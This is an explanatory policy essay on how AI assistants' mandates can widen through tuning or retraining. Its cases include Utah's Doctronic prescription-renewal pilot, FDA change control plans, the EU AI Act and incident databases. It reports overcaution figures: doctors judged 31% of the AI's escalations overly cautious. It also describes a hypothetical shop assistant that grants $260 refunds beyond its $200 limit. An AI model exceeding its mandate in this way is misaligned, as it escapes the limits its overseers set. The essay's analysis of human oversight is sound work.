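Cursor can decide on its own when its assistant should act and when it should ask, but Doctronic, a health technology company, had to settle this with the state of Utah. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled requests from people in Utah to renew prescriptions for common medicines, and it passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Utah normally requires a licensed clinician to authorise a renewal, so the company needed the state's permission. The state published the terms, so this assistant's mandate is easier to examine than those of Airbnb's or Cursor's assistants.

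### What the agreement permits

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* gives that permission for 12 months. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The Division, which licenses Utah's doctors, has agreed not to penalise the AI's renewals as long as Doctronic follows the terms. The agreement relaxes only state rules, so federal rules on changes to medical AI could still apply.

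Two attachments define most of the mandate. Schedule C is the formulary, which lists the only 192 medicines the AI may renew, from blood-pressure pills and antidepressants to vitamins. Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal, which the agreement makes binding. It lets the AI renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The AI may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Patients can renew each medicine only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician.

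A patient starts by proving their identity and photographing the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and escalates the case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Otherwise, it asks whether the medicine is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system approves the renewal if it fits clinical guidelines.

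Schedule B also requires the AI to escalate a case when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when the information conflicts, or when the patient may be having complications from the medicine. These are competence escalations. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, which is a mandate escalation, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

Doctronic has a legal reason to follow these rules. Utah requires telehealth providers to be able to refer patients elsewhere when necessary, and the agreement treats the AI as meeting this requirement if it follows the escalation protocols. The company must also report to the office every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

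Changes to Schedule B need written approval from the office's director, who must consult the Division. Another clause requires a signed document for any change to the agreement itself.

### How many decisions a doctor checks

Schedule B reduces the doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
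| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report that doctors would check 10% of cases in phase two, but under the signed agreement doctors would review every case in that phase, and sampling would begin only in phase three. If each of the 1,000 patients in phase two made one request, doctors would review 1,000 decisions under the agreement, compared with 100 under the press version.

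Accounts also differ on whether the 250 reviews cover all patients together or each class of drug. The signed agreement counts patients, whatever medicine they take. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed this rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which fewer than 250 patients could reach because one person may renew several medicines.

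The change makes the pilot stricter. Under the original rule, if most of the first 250 patients had been taking blood-pressure medicines, the AI could have started sending renewals for blood thinners straight to pharmacies after doctors had reviewed only a handful of them. Schedule C sorts its medicines into nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will have checked at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group leaves phase one.

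The signed agreement lists measures of the AI's performance, including the share of requests it approves and the rate at which doctors agree with it, but doesn't set the scores it needs to advance. Legion Health has a similar agreement for renewing prescriptions, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI to agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

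### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, sometimes because the patient needed new laboratory tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

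A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, and usually disagreed with the first. Fierce Healthcare notes that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This measure is more lenient than the 91%, because a recommendation counts as correct if either doctor approves it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports a more useful comparison, which is that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

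These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic. The state has started an independent evaluation. Doctronic reported risks no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in the cases where the AI and a doctor disagreed, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote about three months into the pilot. At that point, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office.

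Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. In its summary of the results, however, the state office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. It added that reducing overcaution safely would eventually improve access to care, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen."

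### What tuning could change

The published percentages show roughly how much difference tuning could make. Suppose the 31% applies to all the escalated cases, and tuning turns exactly those cases into approvals. The share of requests the AI approves would then be

72% + 0.31 × 28% ≈ 81%

The escalation rate would fall from 28% to about 19%, but the formulary would stay the same, so a patient, pharmacist or legislator who checked that published list of medicines would find no sign of the change.

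Real tuning would be less precise, because the AI would have to recognise the overly cautious cases without a doctor's help. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI originally recommends 720 renewals and escalates 280. Doctors consider 87 of those escalations overly cautious and 193 appropriate. If the tuned system approved all 87 overly cautious cases but also a tenth of the 193, or about 19, nearly one in five of the new approvals would be a case that a doctor wanted to see. Doctors' overall agreement with the AI's approvals would still fall only from 91% to about 90%. To notice the problem, the office would need separate figures for the cases that the AI used to escalate.

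The AI may also have been too confident in some cases. Of the 720 recommended renewals, the first doctor wanted more information in about 65. The second doctor usually disagreed with the first, so many of these renewals may have been fine. But a company that adjusted its system only in response to the 87 overly cautious escalations would ignore these cases.

Doctronic's approval share could rise without any loosening of its escalation rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that Surescripts records which medicines a patient collected but does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure or notes from recent appointments. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or book a free telehealth appointment. If the AI had a recent blood test, it could safely approve some cases it now has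 to escalate. A change in the mix of patients could also raise the approval share.

In phase one, a doctor still approves every renewal, just as a person reviews the drafts written by Airbnb's assistant. Tuning would affect patients only later, when a doctor no longer approves every renewal.

The timing of the tuning therefore matters. If Doctronic loosens the thresholds early in phase one, doctors can check the new approvals before any patient receives the medicine. If it loosens them after a group of medicines has passed its 250 reviews, those reviews covered a more cautious system than the one now sending prescriptions. Doctors would then check the new approvals only after the prescriptions had been sent in phase two, and only a sample of them in phase three. The signed agreement does not require a system to return to phase one after a change.

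### Adding a medicine and loosening a threshold

Doctronic also wants a longer formulary. Matt Pavelle, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the first list was "very conservative". For example, it left out all injectable medicines. The company hopes to add some injectables for diabetes, along with GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe.

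Adding a medicine gives the AI a new kind of case, while loosening an escalation threshold lets it decide more cases of a kind it already handles. The shop from the earlier sections could expand its assistant's role in the same two ways, by raising the refund limit from $200 to $300 or by keeping the limit and letting the assistant accept blurrier photos of broken lamps.

Adding a medicine and loosening the escalation threshold can both put patients at risk. A new medicine may have dangers that the AI's questions don't cover. A looser threshold involves medicines the state has already accepted, but it affects the patients the AI is least sure about. A small change in the threshold for a common medicine could affect more people than adding a rarely used one.

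The two also differ in how much of a trace they leave:

| Change | What the signed agreement contains | Written approval | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a medicine | A complete list, and a ban on renewing anything else | Required | The published formulary |
| Dropping an escalation trigger, such as conflicting information | The trigger, by name | Required | The text of Schedule B |
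| Raising the complexity threshold | A reference to thresholds, without values | Not clearly required | Monthly counts of accepted and denied requests |
| Retraining the AI so that it rates fewer cases as complex | A general plan to update the AI | Not clearly required | The same monthly counts |

The last row is the closest to scope creep through retraining, because an engineer who checked the threshold would find it unchanged. When Meta moved the cut-off for its RADAR system, by contrast, people could compare the old number with the new one.

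Whether a looser threshold would exceed the mandate depends on what the state agreed to. If it agreed that the AI could renew listed medicines whenever guidelines allow, approving more of the straightforward cases is just better performance. If it agreed to a particular level of caution, the same approvals would exceed the mandate. The signed agreement doesn't specify a level of caution, so it doesn't settle the question.

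### Does tuning need written approval?

There is a reasonable argument that it does. Doctronic must follow the safety protocols in Schedule B, which calls the thresholds "predetermined". A threshold is not really predetermined if the company can move it whenever its results suggest a better value. The office seems to agree, since its *Frequently Asked Questions* refer to "agreed thresholds" for complexity in the prescription pilots.

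The signed agreement contains no threshold values. If the office and Doctronic settled on values before signing, the agreement may not protect them, because one clause replaces all other understandings between the parties. Schedule B also provides for "regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters based on emerging medical evidence". Doctronic could argue that a threshold is a safety parameter and that five months of doctors' reviews are medical evidence. The office could reply that "emerging medical evidence" means published research, not the company's own trial results.

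On balance, the wording requires written approval to remove a trigger but does not clearly require it to adjust a trigger's sensitivity. The office could remove the doubt by instructing Doctronic to ask before changing a threshold. This would not require renegotiating anything, because Doctronic must also follow any further safeguards the office prescribes.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave an example of a firmer rule in its May 2026 memorandum. It recommended that Doctronic question patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and on the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, before each renewal. Doctronic would ask about unusual bruising, coughing up blood, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The memorandum also proposed a doctor's visit after about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory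 results for these patients.

A rule like this is much harder to loosen quietly than one about "clinical complexity". Doctronic couldn't give bruising even slightly less weight without contradicting the text. The AI could still drift, because it has to interpret what patients write. A retrained version might read "I bruise easily, but I always have" as a "no" where an earlier version read it as a "yes".

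The memorandum proposed adding these requirements to the agreement, so the office regarded tightening an escalation rule as a contract matter. It would be odd to treat loosening one differently. However, the office's later list of contract changes includes only the new rule for reaching phase two and the removal of two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, so the questions about bleeding may not have become binding.

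The office also claims that it writes its agreements so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less". Nothing in the Doctronic agreement clearly achieves this. Once doctors no longer review every renewal, each escalation the AI avoids saves some of the doctors' time that the company has to pay for. Doctronic may also have an incentive to escalate more, since it sells video visits with its doctors for $39.

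### May the doctors' reviews train the AI?

Every review in phase one pairs the AI's recommendation with a doctor's verdict, which is the kind of data a developer would want for retraining. Tuning doesn't require retraining, though. An engineer could read that 31% of escalations were overly cautious and change one number, without giving the model any patient cases.

Schedule B gives some support for going further. It says Doctronic will improve the system partly through "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". A clinical outcome usually means what happened to the patient, such as a side effect, whereas a doctor's verdict on a renewal is an opinion given before the outcome is known. Still, a company could read the phrase broadly enough to include both.

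Other terms, however, restrict how Doctronic may use patients' data. It may not use the data for advertising "or other commercial purposes", even after removing patients' names, and may store only what it needs for continuity of care and quality assurance. Using the reviews to correct errors within the pilot might count as quality assurance, but using them to improve a product that Doctronic sells in other states looks more commercial. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, interprets the contract strictly. According to a Stanford summary of her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the contract prohibits the company from using patient data for other purposes.

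Doctronic promises patients in *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) that it never uses their information to train AI models. The agreement also requires the company to tell patients precisely how it will use their data, so it would have to change what it tells them before retraining the model on reviewed cases.

So the signed agreement doesn't clearly allow or forbid training on the doctors' reviews, but the company has promised not to train on anything containing patients' information. That leaves only verdicts separated from the patients' details, which would be enough to adjust a threshold but of little use for teaching a model which cases to approve. There is no evidence that Doctronic has trained on the reviews, so the pilot does not document the whole sequence from escalation to retraining to a wider scope.

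### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The strongest public opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors. On 20 April 2026, it asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, even though Schedule B included a promise to share performance results with the state medical board. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because doctors use renewals to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

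The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division and the AI office replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The two directors also pointed out that the Board's role is advisory, and invited it to review the pilot's data with them, including the escalation figures.

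Their main argument is a better response to the demand for immediate suspension than to the Board's underlying concern. Phase one is reasonably safe because a doctor reviews every case, but the later phases are meant to let the AI's prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a doctor reviewing them first. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made this point in a May letter to the office, warning that human review would become episodic. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

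The state gives a better answer when it compares the pilot with ordinary care. In its May memorandum, it notes that doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can also issue emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the review some patients get now. But the state concedes in the same memorandum that missing records matter most in long-term illness, and most of the medicines in the pilot treat long-term conditions.

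Alan Smith, who chairs the Board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months. In the same July article, Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, said the system had so far been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Smith and Boyd could both be right, because a system can escalate too many simple cases and still miss a few serious ones.

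The dispute has changed the pilot. The office and the Board set up a joint working group. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. Doctronic must also meet the stricter condition for leaving phase one. So far, the documented changes to the mandate have mostly narrowed it or slowed its expansion.

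Mello has warned of "scope creep" in this pilot, meaning that vendors may substantially change a system after its adoption without facing the original level of scrutiny. Tuning the thresholds would be an example if Doctronic did it without asking. But this expansion is being debated openly rather than happening unnoticed. The company has discussed the idea with a reporter, the state has published the figures that prompted it, and doctors' organisations are arguing about how much the AI should decide.

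### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on the results published in May. But Doctronic states on its page for patients, updated in July, that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal", which describes phase two. A brief search found no announcement that any group of medicines had advanced to that phase.

Utah has given AI systems other medical tasks. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, covered Doctronic's pilot in October alongside those of Legion, Nolla and August AI. Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's may diagnose mild acne and start treatment with certain creams. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each of its prescriptions. To apply for lighter review, Nolla must show at least 95% agreement with doctors and no case in which the system continued when a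 rule required it to stop. The state granted these powers through separate agreements, so Doctronic's AI did not gain them.

Doctronic's 12 months ended in October 2026. The agreement allows the company to request an extension of up to 12 more months, and the office has stressed that the pilot would not continue without a decision. The same search found no record of the office's decision. If the office extended the pilot, it had a chance to add the missing threshold values to Schedule B and specify which changes to the AI require a new round of reviews.

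## Changes approved in advance under United States and European law

Utah's agreement with Doctronic did not specify the AI's escalation thresholds, but the United States and the European Union have general laws on changing certain AI systems after their first approval. Both let a company set out future changes in advance and then make them without a new approval each time. The American rules cover medical devices, and the European rules cover "high-risk" AI, which includes some medical software.

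### The American change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company must generally apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can have that effect, so a company that retrains its software every month could have to apply every month.

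In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device (U.S. Code, *§ 360e–4*). The company can then make any change consistent with the plan without applying again. The device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't use a plan to sell an inadequate device and fix it later.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is nonbinding guidance, gives the details. FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. A summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment.

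In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and other signals suggest that the patient is becoming unstable. The software's maker wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms.

The description of modifications states that goal in measurable terms. It also states whether software or a person will install each update, how often updates will come, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends that it list a small number of specific changes the company can test, so "improve the model with new data" would be too vague. The agency also suggests limiting how much automatic updates can change the model.

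The modification protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company must choose the pass marks beforehand and keep the test data separate from the training data. The test data should generally come from different hospitals. If a new version fails for a reason related to the planned change, the company records the failure and doesn't release it.

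Training only on escalated cases would probably not meet these requirements, because FDA expects the data to represent the patients the device is meant for, and the cases a system hands to a person are unlikely to do so. A company could still use those cases, but it would also need others, including some that the system had settled alone.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination. It also covers how one change could affect another.

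The FDA asks companies to test each new version against both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original stops small losses from adding up, which was a risk with Cursor's frequent releases. Without it, alarm software allowed to lose two percentage points of its detection rate with each version might fall from 95% to 85% in five updates.

The statute applies a similar rule to new products. Many companies get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its new device with the version from before those changes. According to the FDA, companies can use the changed version for comparison only after the agency has cleared it in a later application.

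### The limit set by intended use

A plan can't take a device beyond its intended use. FDA also generally expects the device to stay within its "indications for use", the conditions and patients for which the agency authorised it.

In the intensive-care example, the company retrains the software and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The software is no worse at its original task, but the company needs a new application before it can offer prediction, because the plan covered only detection. In another example, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The company retrains it on the same images to spot collapsed lungs, which it does just as accurately, but adding that function also requires a new application.

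FDA therefore treats better performance as evidence that a company can submit when asking for a wider role, but the company can't take on that role without approval. The shop's assistant lost this distinction when its training data mixed uncertain cases with refunds above its limit. In both of FDA's examples, though, the company notices the new ability and wants to offer it to hospitals. A retrained model could also start using a new ability without anyone noticing or changing the label.

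Companies have to follow the protocol as well as the list of changes. In a third example, a company retrains ventilator software for a group of patients named in its plan, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one it promised. The company needs a new application even though the plan included the change. The same would apply to a company that promised labels from a panel of specialists and then trained on the answers of whichever nurse took the escalated case.

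Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. FDA expects almost any change to a plan to need a new application, so a company can't simply loosen the plan.

The agency accepted such plans before Congress wrote them into law, as early as 2020 according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One of the early plans it authorised was for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. FDA authorised the software in February 2020. A year later, the agency's action plan for medical AI highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future modifications. The action plan doesn't list those modifications, so it doesn't show how tightly the change control plan limited retraining.

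The FDA now recommends that the public summary of each device describe the planned changes, the tests they must pass and how users will learn about updates. Companies may leave out trade secrets. A hospital could therefore know that a device's software will change without knowing every threshold the company will apply.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that already need outside assessment, and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. An independent body assesses the medical devices, while providers themselves assess most systems for the listed sensitive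 uses.

The Act ties this assessment to the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A later change triggers a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose.

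Under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage from the Act, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The wording suggests that the exception covers changes in how a system performs its existing functions, not the addition of new ones. The same passage treats a system with a new intended purpose as a new system.

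This exception resembles the American plan, but the Act specifies in much less detail what the description must contain. The description must give details of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Technical standards should eventually help providers apply these requirements, but they are late. Where providers assess their own systems, nobody outside the company has to approve the planned changes.

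Article 15 of the Act also requires the developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. This duty plausibly covers the selective-label problem, for example if a triage system wrongly treats chest pain in young women as routine and no nurse sees those messages. It fits scope creep poorly, because scope creep can also result from correct, unbiased decisions.

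Article 72 requires the provider to check that the system still complies after it is sold, by collecting and analysing data on how it performs throughout its life. Some of this data comes from the organisations that use the system. This monitoring would show a falling escalation rate only if the provider had decided to count escalations.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer (an organisation that uses a system) becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital might buy an assistant for booking appointments and start using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The hospital would then have to meet the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

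The law is less clear if nobody makes that decision. If developers retrain the booking assistant on nurses' replies, it may begin to tell patients how urgent their symptoms are while the hospital's documents still describe a booking assistant. A regulator could argue that the hospital changed the purpose by knowingly leaving the assistant in service, but the definition of intended purpose depends on what the provider has written. Scope creep can therefore begin without any of the paperwork that would alert a regulator.

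Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act partly because the standards and national assessment arrangements were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Medical-device law continues to apply in the meantime. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the duties for medical AI could still change.

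### One triage assistant, three changes

A hypothetical assistant reads messages from adult patients, sorts them into emergency, urgent and routine, and hands unclear ones to a nurse. Its developer retrains it on the nurses' answers. In this example, the FDA has authorised the assistant with a change control plan for improving its accuracy, and an independent body in the EU has assessed it along with a similar description of future retraining. A real assistant built on a language model would be new, since MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

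The first kind of change makes the assistant better at sorting the messages it already handles. United States and European law both allow this without a new approval if the change matches the description approved in advance and the new version passes the agreed tests. The developer then approves each release through its own quality procedures.

Next, the assistant escalates less. FDA's intensive-care example suggests that a plan could include this, because reducing unnecessary escalations is much like reducing false alarms. The plan would need a separate limit on missed emergencies, as the following invented figures show:

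| Per 1,000 messages | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to a nurse | 300 | 150 |
| Sorted by the assistant alone | 700 | 850 |
| Sorted wrongly by the assistant | 35 | 34 |
| Accuracy when sorting alone | 95% | 96% |
| Emergencies the assistant sorted alone | 28 | 34 |
| Emergencies it missed | 1 | 2 |

The assistant is more accurate on the messages it sorts, but it misses twice as many emergencies because fewer of them reach a nurse. A plan that tested only accuracy would allow this version. A limit on missed emergencies per 1,000 messages could stop it, but the developer would need to test far more than 1,000 messages to reliably distinguish a rate of one miss per 1,000 from a rate of two.

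If the plan doesn't mention escalation, the developer has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety. Here it clearly could, so the developer would have to submit a new application in the United States. In the EU, the developer would need a new assessment if the change affected compliance, for example with the requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

Under both regimes, however, the developer makes the initial judgement. If it doesn't measure escalations, it may believe it has released an ordinary accuracy update. FDA's guidance offers some protection, because the developer must check that a change has not harmed the device's other specifications. That helps only if the original application listed the handover rule or the escalation rate among them.

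Finally, the assistant starts sorting messages about children. FDA authorised it for adults, so this would normally need a new application, even if tests showed the same accuracy for children. A plan can cover improvements for a subgroup of the authorised patients, such as adults with a rare heart condition, but not an extension to children. In the EU, the change alters the intended purpose and requires a new assessment. If a hospital made the change without the developer, the hospital could become the provider and have to arrange the assessment itself.

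| Change | Who must approve in the United States | Who must approve in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate sorting, as planned | FDA in advance, then the developer for each version | Independent body in advance, then the developer for each version |
| Fewer escalations, as planned | FDA in advance, then the developer for each version | Independent body in advance, then the developer for each version |
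| Fewer escalations, not in the plan | FDA, if safety or effectiveness could change significantly | Independent body, if the change affects compliance |
| Children as new patients | FDA | Independent body |

### Whether plans suit systems that keep learning

Critics of one-off approval object that it relies on tests of a system at a single moment. The FDA partly agrees. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports the agency's view that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. A triage assistant might pass every test and then encounter a new illness a few months later.

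Generative AI makes the problem harder. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), regulatory consultant Adrienne Lenz points out that a design change after release normally triggers a new check, but a generative system may change continuously, or its performance may drift without a distinct modification. The device's maker may not control the change, because many such products rely on a model that another company can update on its own schedule.

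Advance plans answer this criticism well where it concerns planned retraining. FDA doesn't need to examine the tenth version of the alarm software if it has already approved the goal, the data, the tests and the pass marks. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans.

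These plans are less effective against drift. A company can only plan for changes it foresees, and the FDA prefers the list of planned changes to be short and specific. If the patients change while the software stays the same, there is no modification for the plan to govern. The company needs continuing measurements to notice the problem, and someone with the authority to act on them.

FDA is considering how to approve changes to generative AI devices in advance. On 18 August 2026, the agency invited comments on a discussion paper that covers evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists the monitoring options: repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for drift. A modified device would be retested on the same benchmarks, and a change control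 plan could be one way to arrange this.

Having clinicians review a random sample of messages would help most in detecting a fall in escalation, because the sample would include messages the assistant had sorted alone. Repeating the original benchmarks would help less if they contained only clear-cut cases and didn't test whether the assistant should escalate a case.

The paper also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device companies, welcomes the idea because it could save companies time and money while giving FDA more evidence. Lenz is more sceptical, noting that FDA has offered a similar trade-off before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. She also says the paper does not discuss how companies should set the requirements that determine their pass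 marks when a generative system's outputs vary so much.

The proposed method for judging risk would at least make a change in escalation easier to see. It considers how serious an error would be and how independently the software acts, from only giving information to acting without supervision. A triage assistant that stops passing doubtful messages to a nurse becomes more independent, even if its official task stays the same. But the paper is not draft guidance, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

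### Why an ordinary support assistant needs no approval

An ordinary support assistant falls under neither regime's approval requirements. The shop's assistant isn't a medical device, so FDA doesn't regulate its retraining, and granting refunds isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The July amendment also clarifies that AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience does not perform a safety function, which limits another way a system can be classed as high-risk. An EU shop would generally have to tell customers they are dealing with an AI, but it wouldn't need approval to let that AI grant larger refunds.

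The answer could change if the assistant took on a different job, such as deciding whether a customer is creditworthy, which is on the EU list. For everything else, the decision depends on company policy and, if the shop buys its assistant, on the contract with the vendor.

The shop could borrow the structure of a change control plan. Its policy could allow retraining to improve decisions on refunds up to $200, require every larger refund to go to staff, and require each new version to be compared with both the original and the previous one. Any other change would need the head of support's signature. The policy would take perhaps a page, and in writing it the shop would decide the limits of the assistant's mandate, which it had not done when the assistant began granting $260 refunds.

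The vendor contract would need its own terms. The FDA has asked how device makers can detect and respond to changes in other companies' models, and has mentioned contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The shop's contract could similarly require notice before any update that affects handovers, and give the shop the right to test the update or keep the old version for a time. A small shop may have little power to negotiate such terms, so a cap enforced by its own refund software would be more dependable.

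### Limits on reusing conversations

Privacy law can restrict retraining at an earlier stage, when a company turns customers' conversations into training data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on factors such as its link to the original one, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, and the possible consequences for the person.

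A customer who sends the shop a photo of a broken lamp wants a refund. Using the conversation to improve refund decisions is fairly close to that purpose, especially if the shop removes names and told the customer about the practice beforehand. Selling the conversation to train an unrelated product would be much harder to justify. Even a compatible use needs a legal basis, and the messages in the triage example would face stricter rules because they contain health information. The July amendment to the AI Act lets more companies use such sensitive data, but only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

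The United States has no equivalent general federal law, but regulators have acted against particular uses. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice sued Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. They accused the company of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon had said it kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The resulting court order bars Amazon from creating or improving any data product with voice data that customers have asked it to delete.

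A support vendor's own use of conversations can also create legal risk. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called customer service lines sued Google, whose AI the companies used to handle or analyse calls. In February 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed under the state's wiretapping law. The judge found it enough at that stage that Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own models, and did not decide whether it had done so.

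These rules could stop the shop from training on some conversations, but they don't distinguish competence escalations from mandate escalations. If customers have validly agreed to let the shop use their chats "to improve our assistant", that permission covers both the unclear photo and the staff member's approval of a $260 refund.

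## What the public incident record shows

Approval rules and privacy law apply before anything goes wrong. Public databases of AI incidents record what went wrong afterwards, so they are a natural place to look for scope creep caused by retraining. An incident would be a full example if it passed four tests:

1. The assistant had a narrow mandate.
2. Its developers updated it with data from its use.
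3. That data included cases the assistant had escalated.
4. Its scope grew beyond the mandate before anyone responsible noticed.

The imaginary shop's assistant passes all four when it starts granting $260 refunds. A brief search of the web and 2026 news found no real incident that passes all four. The search did not go through the databases entry by entry, so they may still contain a match.

### Collecting and coding 695 incidents

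*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents by how the interaction between people and an AI agent broke down. The incidents come from all 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, as of June 2026. Both collect publicly reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or controversy, and link to the press coverage.

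The researchers searched these records for 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against the linked reports and excluded 255 because no real agent was involved, nothing had failed, or the failure lay outside the interaction, as in a dispute over training data. They defined "agent" broadly, and in 65% of the remaining incidents a person was involved at every step, as in an ordinary chat.

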